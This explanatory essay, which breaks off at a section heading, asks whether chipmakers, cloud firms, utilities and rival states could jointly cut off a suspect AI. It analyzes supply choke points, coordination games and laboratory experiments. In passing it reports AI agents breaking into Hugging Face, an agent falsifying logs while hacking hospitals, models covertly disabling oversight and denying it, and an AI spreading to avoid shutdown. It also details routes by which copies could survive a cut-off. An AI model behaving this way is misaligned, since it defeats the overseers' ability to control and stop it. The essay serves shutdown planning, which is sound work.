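# Could chipmakers, cloud firms, grid operators and rival states jointly cut off a suspect AI?

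## What a joint refusal to support an AI would involve

An AI system is software that runs on computer chips. The most capable systems run in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers that need power, cooling and an internet connection. Different companies usually supply these things. Some firms design chips and others manufacture them, cloud firms own servers and rent out their computing power, and utilities sell the electricity. A joint refusal is an agreed or parallel decision by several of these suppliers to stop providing what an AI needs to run. If it works, the AI is cut off, meaning it can no longer run at a scale that matters, though a stray copy may survive.

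The idea of a joint refusal comes up in debates about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. In a real case, people would probably dispute the evidence of misalignment, so a better name for the target is a suspect AI, meaning a system that some parties have reason to think is acting against human control. Turning off a server is easy, but it is hard to get several companies, and perhaps several governments, to turn off the right servers in the same week.

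### The dependence argument

People might be able to cut off an AI because it depends on them for electricity and chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, described this dependence in answer to the fear that a powerful AI might kill everyone at once. The electricity comes from a grid that people run and repair. Advanced chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes a supply chain with only a few key players at each step, where much of the know-how is in engineers' heads. An AI that killed these people would soon stop running. This gives an AI with long-term goals a reason to keep people alive, but it doesn't show that people could switch it off. Workers have leverage only if they can withhold their labor and nobody replaces them. The supplies also differ in how quickly losing them would stop an AI. A server without electricity stops when its backup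 power runs out, while a server whose owner cannot buy new chips may run for years.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, has tried to estimate when AI will stop depending on people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots behind them, that could go on making copies of itself if every human died. No such population exists. In early 2026 she thought it more likely than not that one would exist within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who covers AI, put the chance at under 10% within twenty years. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee did not object. She wants somebody to track that number as it shrinks, because once it falls to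 thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could keep an AI going. She also says AI systems might take control while they still need humans for physical work.

Most of the tens of millions of people whose work AI depends on, such as quartz miners, cannot stop an AI by walking off the job on their own. A cut-off depends on the much smaller number who can close an account, block a connection or open a breaker.

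### Who would do the unplugging

Strong AI systems run across many computers, and no one person or body can shut off all of them. President Trump's remark about dangerous AIs, that we "always have something to stop them," quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), expresses a popular view but leaves open who "we" are. A dangerous AI may also be useful, so the hospitals, banks and ministries that rely on it would lose something if it were shut off. That gives them a reason to object, delay or ask somebody else to go first, and objecting is easier when the danger is unclear. The suppliers have interests of their own. A cloud firm would lose a paying customer, and *Can we just pull the plug?*, a short web essay from If Anyone Builds It on the dangers of superintelligence, says it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue. A government may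 worry that its rival will keep the AI and pull ahead.

*Takeover Not Required*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as its author's own view, takes the reply furthest. The essay grants that people could physically shut down servers, power grids or even the internet, but argues that they would fail to agree to do it. Its example is from 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected to the lost output and the risk to life, and people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. A real emergency would be a better reason for a blackout than a tribute, but the essay argues that an emergency moves people only if they share a belief in it, and that organized opposition tends to form against any expensive measure.

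The "who is we" reply is persuasive about national blackouts but less so about smaller measures. Closing a suspect AI's accounts at a handful of cloud firms would cost a tiny fraction of what a blackout would, and most of the public would never notice. The essay is about an AI that already runs much of the economy. For an AI that does not, the reply identifies a coordination problem but doesn't show that coordination is hopeless.

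### Three things that go by the name of a kill switch

The simplest case is an owner switching off its own system. OpenAI overhauled its procedures for this after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reports that an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The procedure may fail for technical reasons, but OpenAI can use it without anyone else's consent.

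A government order to halt an AI involves at least one more party. The legal scholar Perez (2026) describes one such order in *The Law of Stop*. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and finished restoring access on July 1. The order worked because one company controlled access to both models and complied, though it protested. The case doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had refused, or if copies had been running abroad. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced that July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI that had escaped control. DW pointed out in *US floats AI 'kill switch'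 to stop rogue AI models* (2026) that this power would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven firms.

Independent suppliers have no common boss, and none can command the others. Each has its own contracts, regulator and opinion of the evidence, so a joint refusal depends entirely on their agreeing to act together. An owner shutting down its own AI needs no joint action, and a government giving an order to a firm needs only a little. These cases can overlap. If an AI runs in two countries, an order from one government reaches only part of it, and someone must also get the other government to refuse support.

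### Weights, training and running a copy

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Running the model means loading the file onto chips and computing outputs with it. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run a copy without repeating the training.

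Training an AI takes far more hardware than running one copy of it, as a rough calculation shows. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, round numbers chosen for illustration, would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years for that, so finishing in a month takes about 5,800 such chips. Running one copy mostly requires enough memory to hold the model's file. At two bytes per weight, the file fills 200 gigabytes, which fits on three chips with 80 gigabytes each. A single copy can therefore run outside a data center, but an AI operating at scale still depends on data centers because thousands of copies would again need thousands of chips.

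In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study of US shutdown powers, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that the sites that could run an AI system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. So a coalition that could stop anyone from training the next model might still fail to stop copies of the current one.

Model weights do nothing by themselves. Perez explains that when a model "sends an email", it only outputs a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account does the sending. Revoking that program's passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop the emails, whatever the model outputs. Suppliers can therefore cut off an AI without its cooperation, but they need to cooperate with each other.

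### Three cloud firms in two rival states

Suppose copies of a suspect AI are running on rented servers at three cloud firms. Firms A and B operate in state X, and firm C operates in a rival state, Y. Somebody pays the bills on time. The developer either cannot stop the copies, because it does not control the accounts they run under, or will not, because it considers the alarm false. Firm A's engineers are convinced that the AI is spreading to avoid shutdown. Firm B finds the logs ambiguous. The government of Y suspects that X has exaggerated the danger to hold back a competitor.

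This scenario is plausible, and Colgan and colleagues describe a similar one. In their case, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased hardware, under terms that leave the original developer no operational control. The agent then breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while giving the firm falsified logs. Their case takes place in one country, where a court could eventually order a reluctant data center operator to comply, but no court has that power over both X and Y.

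Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides terms for describing the three firms' position. A party's payoff is the value it places on an outcome, expressed as a single number that covers money, safety, reputation and anything else it cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Free-riding means benefiting from a result that others bring about without contributing to it.

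In a simple example with three firms, A, B and C, serving the AI is worth 2 to each firm and a successful cut-off is worth 5 to each, but the cut-off works only if all three refuse. If all three serve, each gets 2. A firm that refuses alone gets 0, because it loses the customer and the AI keeps running elsewhere. So "everybody serves" is an equilibrium, even though each firm would get 5 if all of them refused. "Everybody refuses" is also an equilibrium, because a firm that went back to serving would get 2 instead of 5. If any two refusals were enough, C could free-ride when A and B refused, getting 5 from the cut-off and 2 from its customer, for a total of 7. A and B would each rather be in C's place.

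The value a firm places on a cut-off depends on how dangerous it thinks the suspect AI is, so disputes about the evidence affect the same payoffs. If firm C thinks the danger is slight and values a cut-off at only 1, it will serve the AI even when its refusal would decide whether the AI is cut off.

### What the refusal has to achieve

A joint refusal can succeed only if enough parties are willing to join, they stay in, nobody gets around them, and all of this happens fast enough.

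How many parties must refuse depends on what the others can still supply. If two cloud firms close the AI's accounts and a third does not, the copies at the third keep running, and it may have room for the copies from the other two. Where the AI runs also matters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly simple if the AI is confined to data centers. In the paper's more pessimistic scenario, many copies are running on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

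Agreement to cut off an AI is hard to reach even between two parties in one country. In the June dispute, Perez reports, the US government cited a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards, and Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. Rival states would start from much less trust. A suspect AI might also tamper with the evidence, and Perez cites experiments in which models covertly disabled their oversight and denied it when questioned. The shutdown itself can also do damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the off-switch argument assumes, among other things, that people can interrupt the dangerous activity without creating a greater hazard. Closing one customer's account comes close to meeting that assumption, but cutting power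 to a building that also houses a hospital's records does not.

The parties have to keep refusing until everyone who holds the AI's weights has erased them, or until the danger has passed for some other reason. A cut-off doesn't delete the weights, which can be stored on a disk at almost no cost, and a copy can start again on the day a supplier relents. A party defects if it keeps serving the AI, openly or in secret, while others refuse, and one large defector may be enough to keep the AI running.

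An AI could get around a joint refusal even if every participant kept its promise. A reseller could rent servers from a participating firm that is acting in good faith, then pass them on under another name. In the case Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent creates more credentials for itself under its operator's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what to revoke.

The coalition must notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out before the AI can establish itself somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against a system that moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A cloud firm may need only minutes to carry out the decision, but agreement takes longer with every party whose consent the plan requires. In the example, the coalition needs firm C, whose consent probably has to wait for talks between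 two governments that distrust each other.

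## Who controls the chips, servers, networks and electricity

The three cloud firms in the example depend on other suppliers. Each kind of input an AI needs, such as chips or electricity, is a supply layer. A layer is a choke point if so few parties control it that they could stop the supply just by refusing to provide it. The best choke points are in chip manufacturing, but a refusal there would take years to hurt an AI that is already running. The suppliers that could stop a running AI within a day are more numerous, and some of them can't do it without shutting down many other things too.

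### Machines, factories and memory

Factories print the circuits of the most advanced AI chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines for this. The Dutch government licenses their export, and the United States has influence because the machines contain American parts. No other layer has so few suppliers. But a refusal by ASML to sell would take longer to have an effect than a refusal at any other layer, because chip factories would keep using the machines they have. Those machines would run worse over time without ASML's spare parts and technicians.

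Most AI chips come from foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The research firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Another firm, Counterpoint Research, put TSMC's share at 73%, with South Korea's Samsung second and China's SMIC third. These figures cover all kinds of chips, so they don't measure TSMC's share of AI chips.

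TSMC has competitors at the leading edge too. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had products made with the newest process generation, 2-nanometer, on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. These were a laptop processor and a phone chip, but Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that Samsung has also won orders for AI chips, including one of Nvidia's. For now, the competitors could replace only a little of what TSMC makes, because advanced production is short everywhere. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes part of the industry's record revenue to that shortage.

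AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so one government has jurisdiction over about five-sixths of the supply. Micron is American. In February, TrendForce (2026) expected Nvidia to buy the next generation of this memory from all three, partly because no single supplier could make enough for its new Rubin chips. If one of them refused to sell, Nvidia would probably have to make fewer chips, but it could still make some.

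An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so even a foundry's refusal would take that long to affect deliveries. Another difficulty is that none of these firms sells anything to an AI. ASML sells to foundries, and SK Hynix sells to chip companies that supply half the industry. They could refuse one suspect AI only by making their customers promise not to serve it, and those customers would have to demand the same promise from their own customers.

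### Chip designers

The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use. Google and Amazon design their own, AMD is a smaller American rival, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. The US government therefore has jurisdiction over all the major designers except Huawei.

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts Google's share of the world's AI computing power at roughly a quarter, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, measured in 8-bit operations per second. These figures imply a world total of about 20 million. Almost 4 million of Google's come from chips it designed itself, so Nvidia could not withhold about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia supplied most of the computing power held by the other big American owners. In China,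 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source during 2025, at least by the chips' rated performance.

If a chip designer refused to supply an AI company, the first effect would be to stop the company's computing power from growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If suppliers had frozen its fleet at the end of 2024, OpenAI would have started 2026 with less than a quarter of the computing power it actually had, a severe setback for a company racing its competitors. But a suspect AI already running on installed chips would have kept running. Chips already on their way would also have arrived, and Epoch notes that weeks or months can pass between delivery and a cluster starting work.

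Chipmakers could act faster if chips needed their permission to keep running. Perez cites proposals for a built-in security module that would stop a chip unless somebody regularly renewed its license. A refusal to renew would take effect in days or weeks. In 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave hardware controls of this kind its lowest readiness grade, reserved for technology without a working prototype. Such controls also would not affect the millions of chips already installed without them.

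### Cloud firms and private data centers

Whoever runs the servers can stop an AI quickly, and without much damage to anyone else, by closing its accounts. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. The remaining 24% or so belonged to everyone else, including Elon Musk's xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, and smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave.

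At most four companies are needed for a majority. Google has about 25%, and the other four of the big five share about 46%. The largest three of those four must have at least three-quarters of that 46%, or 34.5%, which with Google's share makes nearly 60%.

Some of the best-known AI developers rent their servers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Some of these cloud firms have also invested in the developers they serve. An AI that ran only on the servers its developer usually rents would depend on two or three companies, all under American law. But American cloud firms often build data centers abroad, where the host country has jurisdiction over the building and the United States has jurisdiction over the company.

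Closing an account takes minutes once somebody has decided to do it and knows which account to close. In June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites, but nobody could set such a short deadline for a foundry.

It can be hard to find out who can close a suspect AI's cloud account. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes chains of rental. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power from smaller cloud firms and rents it out to its own customers, so the smaller firm may know only that Microsoft is using the machines. Some sites also have several owners, including property developers and outside investors. Some companies have pledged their data centers as security for loans, which gives lenders a strong interest in keeping the servers running, even though they don't operate them.

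### Network access

An AI on a server without a network connection can still compute, but it can't send anything out or receive new instructions. An internet carrier can disconnect a customer within minutes. It can also block particular internet addresses and leave the rest of the building connected, though the target can move to a new address.

Internet access has no dominant supplier comparable to TSMC in chipmaking. Thousands of companies sell it, each under the law of the country where it operates. A large data center usually buys from several carriers so that it stays online when one fails, and all of them would have to refuse service to cut it off. The biggest cloud firms also own or lease long-distance cables, so Google, for example, is partly its own carrier. Networks may be more useful for detecting an AI than for cutting it off. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests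 that internet providers could look for data traffic typical of a model being trained across many small sites, though he concedes that a competent adversary might disguise it.

### Electricity from the grid and from the site

Electricity is a choke point for a single data center but not for AI as a whole. A data center normally has one local utility, which can cut it off. But the United States alone has around 3,000 utilities, and an AI with copies in ten places may depend on ten of them, each with its own state or national regulator. Utilities can easily spot large users, though. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch compares to the use of 1.5 million American homes.

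Cutting grid power would not stop the servers at once, because data centers have backup power. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and sites commonly store enough fuel for a day or two. After that they need deliveries. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a site that draws 100 megawatts would need about 25,000 liters an hour, or nearly a full tanker truck. If the site's owner opposed the cut-off, it would therefore take a day or two to work, and only if fuel companies also refused to deliver. If the owner cooperated, the cut-off would be unnecessary, because the owner could shut down the servers directly.

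Some sites also have their own power plants. xAI installed gas turbines at its first large data center, in Memphis, so that it would not have to wait for a bigger grid connection. If a site runs entirely on gas, the pipeline company would have to cut off its supply instead of the utility. The pipeline company has much the same ability to do so, and stored gas rarely lasts long, but anyone trying to shut down the AI would have to identify and persuade one more company.

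### Six places to halt a running agent

The layers described so far keep a model running. An agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, has a few more parts. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | Why a halt there is partial |
|---|---|---|
| The model, which produces the output | The model's provider | Instructions it has already issued may still go through |
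| The connections to tools and other services | The firm that deploys the agent | The agent's program may try again or find another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | The deploying firm or a cloud operator | The program can start again on another server |
| The servers that run the model | The model's provider | The program keeps running, with requests already under way |
| The chips | The chipmaker or a regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
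| The power supply | The utility or the data center | What the agent did elsewhere remains, and the logs may be damaged |

The third and fourth rows are separate because the agent's program and the model usually run on different firms' servers. Suppose an agent has scheduled a payment for one o'clock. If the provider stops the model at noon, the payment may still go out, because the program needs no further output to send it. If the deploying firm shuts down the program's server instead, the model keeps answering its other users, including any other copy of the same agent. Perez adds that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face revealed a seventh place. OpenAI's agents had been communicating through a shared software repository that they were only supposed to read, and closing it would have separated them.

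The fourth row matters most for a cut-off, because without servers the model produces no new output and leftover programs get no further instructions. The table assigns this row to the model's provider, which fits a developer that serves its own model. But the big cloud firms also offer other companies' models to their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that the developer may then lack operational control over the computing power. In the previous section's example, where copies run on servers rented under somebody else's accounts, only the cloud firms control those servers.

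### What concentration makes easier

Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Coordinating so few companies is easier than coordinating many, since five would need ten bilateral conversations for each to reach an understanding with every other, while fifty would need 1,225. The US government could also put pressure on all five. It has no similar leverage over China's 5% of computing power, but that share is smaller than Google's alone.

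Concentration also makes AI chips easier to monitor. Barnett notes that the vast majority of them, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. New chips are even easier to track because only a small number of factories make them. *Technical Requirements* found no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers or to inspecting data centers periodically. An inspector can see whether a data center is running, but it is much harder to tell from outside which model is running in it.

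Controlling most of the world's computing power may not be enough, though. The 29% outside the big five comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That is a thousand times the 5,800 chips that the illustrative training run in the previous section needed for a month, and running a copy takes only a few chips. Barnett similarly argues that even if governments can track a large share of the chips, the number they miss may be enough to defeat them.

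### When the owner is the developer

Some of the big five also develop AI themselves, so they are less independent of AI developers than they may appear. Google develops the Gemini models, designs the chips they run on and owns the data centers. If others suspected a Gemini model and Google disagreed, no outside cloud provider could cut it off. The only outsiders with leverage would be utilities, network carriers, and the foundries and memory makers, whose refusal to supply Google would take years to have an effect. Meta is in a similar position, except that it buys most of its chips from Nvidia and rents some servers from other companies. SpaceX also owns data centers and now rents part of them to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more of their hardware, so they may not always rely on rented servers.

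China has the beginnings of a separate supply chain, in which Huawei designs chips, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT makes memory. CXMT's share of the ordinary memory market rose from 4% to 10% in a year, though Counterpoint Research does not list it among the makers of high-bandwidth memory. A refusal by American firms would do little to an AI already running on Huawei chips in a Chinese data center.

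### One model among many on the same site

If the owner won't cooperate, then, the fast options are to cut the network or the power, and cutting the power is less selective. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and Epoch estimates that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a 100-megawatt site can hold roughly 71,000 of them. A thousand copies of the illustrative model from the previous section, at three chips each, would occupy about 3,000 chips, or 4% of the site. A utility that cut the site's power to stop them would also shut down the other 96% of the chips.

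Owners use that 96% in different ways. Epoch AI divides the big companies' use into cloud services for customers, their own AI research, and products such as search and advertising, and says it cannot tell which is largest. A cloud customer could be a hospital or a bank. According to Epoch, most AI computing power even worldwide probably does not go to the leading developers. Its central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and the top ends of its ranges add up to 8.8 million, less than half of the roughly 20 million worldwide.

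A utility can measure how much electricity a data center uses, but not which servers are running the suspect model, and it may have no way to disconnect only those servers. The data center's operator can usually find them and turn them off. The utility can therefore probably help most by threatening to cut power to the whole site unless the operator shuts those servers down within an hour. The threat is weaker if the operator has enough diesel to run its generators for two days, and weaker still if everyone knows that the cut would also affect other services running in the building.

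## How many suppliers must refuse for a cut-off to work

How many suppliers must refuse depends on how their decisions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three kinds of joint task. In some tasks only the total matters, as when villagers raise money for a bridge. In a weakest-link task, the smallest contribution sets the result. If each family on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the island's protection depends on the lowest stretch. In a best-shot task, the largest contribution sets the result, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and only one needs to succeed.

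To cut off an AI, every supplier in at least one supply layer, such as chips, servers or electricity, must refuse. Within a layer, this is a weakest-link task because suppliers are substitutes. If nine of ten cloud firms close the AI's accounts, the tenth can still host it. Across layers, it is a best-shot task because the AI needs all of them together, and extra electricity cannot make up for missing servers.

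Two suppliers are substitutes only if the AI can move between them. If it is confined to one building, the only utility that must refuse is the one serving that building. If it can copy itself to other sites, every utility that serves a suitable data center must refuse. A refusal also helps only if it would take effect in time, which rules out ASML.

Hirshleifer showed that people fall less far short of what the group needs in weakest-link tasks than in tasks where the total contribution counts, and further short in best-shot tasks. A cloud firm that knows its refusal is indispensable cannot leave the job to other cloud firms. But cloud firms and utilities may each hope that the other will act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on players who chose in turn and found the pattern it predicts.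 A coalition would therefore do well to agree beforehand which layer will act.

### The chance of closing at least one layer

Suppose that supplier j in layer i refuses with probability pᵢⱼ, and that the suppliers decide independently, so that one firm's decision is no clue to another's. A layer closes only if all its suppliers refuse, and the chance of that is the product of their probabilities. The AI keeps running only if every layer stays open. So the chance of a cut-off is

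P = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − ∏ⱼ pᵢⱼ)

where the inner product runs over the suppliers in a layer and the outer one over the layers. The table applies the formula to three layers, with 3, 10 and 50 suppliers, when every supplier refuses with the same probability p.

| | p = 0.95 | p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of 3 closes | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Layer of 10 closes | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Layer of 50 closes | 0.08 | less than 0.001 |
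| At least one layer closes | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The smallest layer contributes most to the chance of a cut-off. With p at 0.95, the layer of three alone gives a chance of 0.86. Adding the layer of ten raises it to 0.94, and the layer of fifty adds less than one percentage point more. A coalition would have even odds of closing a layer of fifty only if each supplier refused with a probability of nearly 0.99. Anyone organizing a refusal in a hurry should probably start with the smallest layer that can stop the AI in time.

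These values of p are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the result is sensitive to them. Even if each supplier is 80% likely to refuse, a cut-off is only slightly more likely than not.

### One state with firms in every layer

Real suppliers do not decide independently. For example, a government might order its firms to keep serving the AI. Suppose state Y has one firm in each of the three layers and a 20% chance of giving that order. If it does, all three layers stay open, whatever the other 60 suppliers do. If it doesn't, every firm refuses with probability 0.95 as before. The chance of a cut-off is then 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76. Lowering the refusal probabilities for Y's three firms to allow for the order, but still treating the firms as independent, would give 0.85. That is too high because the formula counts each layer as a separate chance of success, when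 a single order can remove all three.

For an AI running in China on Chinese chips, for instance, adding more layers to the coalition's plan does little good if Beijing decides against the cut-off.

Shared causes can also help the coalition. Suppose fifty firms in one layer all obey the same regulator, and there is a 0.95 probability that it orders them to refuse. The layer then closes with probability 0.95, compared with 0.08 if each firm decided independently with a 0.95 chance of refusing. Counting separate decisions is therefore more useful than counting firms. The evidence against the AI is also a shared cause, since suppliers looking at the same ambiguous logs may all hesitate at once.

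### Bringing the AI below a working level

A cut-off can work even if some suppliers don't refuse, because the coalition only has to push the computing power still open to the AI below the minimum it needs to run at a scale that matters. Suppose fifty equal cloud firms each have 2% of the computing power, and the AI needs 10%. The cut-off fails only if five or more firms keep serving the AI. If each firm independently refuses with probability 0.95, the chance that at most four defect is 0.90, compared with 0.08 when all fifty had to refuse. In a layer of ten equal firms, each has 10%, so a single defector can still keep the AI running and the chance of success stays at 0.60. It can therefore be easier to cut an AI off from many small suppliers than from a few big ones.

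Actual cloud firms differ greatly in size. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so if the AI needs 10% and every other supplier refuses, Google alone decides whether the cut-off works. But a supplier that defects can offer less than its total capacity, because most of its chips are probably busy. It might have to turn away paying customers to make room for a large AI.

The working level could also be very low. A thousand copies of the illustrative model in the first section would need only about 0.015% of the world's AI computing power. Even a fairly small cloud firm could supply that, so nearly every firm would have to refuse. If the AI instead needed as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, about 8.5% of the world total, few firms could supply it alone. The coalition may not know which case it faces. It also has to count any computing power that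 no supplier controls.

A working level makes the coalition's task more like one where the total counts, which brings back some of the free-riding that a weakest-link task discourages. If the cut-off can succeed despite four defectors, each firm may hope to be one of them. But the coalition can also allow for uncertainty by recruiting more firms than it expects to need. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it lay. The uncertainty was especially harmful in weakest-link groups, where nobody could make up for one member's low contribution.

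### Experiments with weakest-link groups

The layer formula treats p as fixed, but a firm's willingness to refuse depends partly on whether it expects the others to refuse. Economists study this with the minimum-effort game. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reported the first laboratory test, and *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking. In each round a player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. For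 a supplier, 1 could stand for doing nothing and 7 for closing the AI's account and then checking whether the AI is still buying through resellers.

After the third round, at least one player in each of the seven large groups was choosing 1, and by the tenth round 72% of players were. But when fixed pairs played the same game, 12 of 14 reached 7.

The players seem to have understood the game. When the experimenters removed the 10-cent cost of choosing a higher number, 84% of players in the large groups chose 7 immediately and 96% did by the fifth round. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

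Group size matters so much because a single low choice sharply reduces the payoff from choosing 7. Suppose each of the other players will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays $1.30 if all of them choose 7 and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 pays a certain $0.70. A player therefore needs at least an even chance that everyone else will choose 7. That requires 50% confidence in the other player in a pair, but just over 95% confidence in each of the 14 others in a group of 15. Adding suppliers may likewise lower each one's willingness to refuse, which would make large layers harder to close than the formula implies.

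*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several experiments with versions of this game. The table gives each group's lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
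| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Groups of three players did much worse than groups of two, which is discouraging even for layers with only a few suppliers. But unlike suppliers, most of these players could not talk to each other.

### Growing the group and raising the reward

Weber's own experiment tested whether a large group could succeed if it started small. Two students played for several rounds, and others then joined, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the results of all earlier rounds. Five of these groups kept their lowest choice at 3 or above for at least two rounds with all twelve players, and three of the five reached 7. The lowest choice always fell to 1 in the five sessions that began with twelve players and in the three where newcomers joined without knowing the group's history.

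The experiment was small, and when Weber counted each session as one observation, the advantage of the informed groups was only weakly significant. Still, the result suggests that two or three cloud firms could start by jointly refusing service in minor cases, such as closing a fraudster's accounts, and then admit other firms that had seen them do it. They would have to start well before an emergency, because Weber's groups needed 22 rounds to form and play.

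A coalition could also raise the reward for success. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, put students in Cleveland and Barcelona into "firms" of four. Each student chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and received a bonus that depended on the lowest effort in the firm. The bonus was small for the first ten rounds, and by the tenth round the lowest effort was zero in 45 of 58 firms. With that bonus, moving from zero to 10 hours was worthwhile only if a student was at least 94% confident that each of the other three would work at least 10 hours. With the largest bonus, about 71% confidence was enough (Brandts and Cooper give 76%, but their payoffs imply the lower figure).

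The experimenters raised the bonus in 38 firms stuck at zero. Ten rounds later, all four students were choosing 40 hours in 15 of those firms, while the lowest effort was still zero in 11. Larger increases worked no better than smaller ones (Brandts and Cooper 2006). All four students reached 40 hours in 7 of the 24 firms with the largest bonus and in 8 of the 14 with smaller ones. Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked mainly as a signal that gave everyone a reason to try again at the same moment. When they later cut the bonus in 19 firms, 10 still had the same lowest effort nine rounds later.

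If suppliers behave similarly, a modest payment for lost revenue, announced to all of them at once, might help as much as a generous one. Suppliers would probably also need some way to check each other's refusals. These students could see what each of the others had chosen, and Brandts and Cooper report that recovery was much less likely when players learned only the lowest choice.

### Students playing for a few dollars

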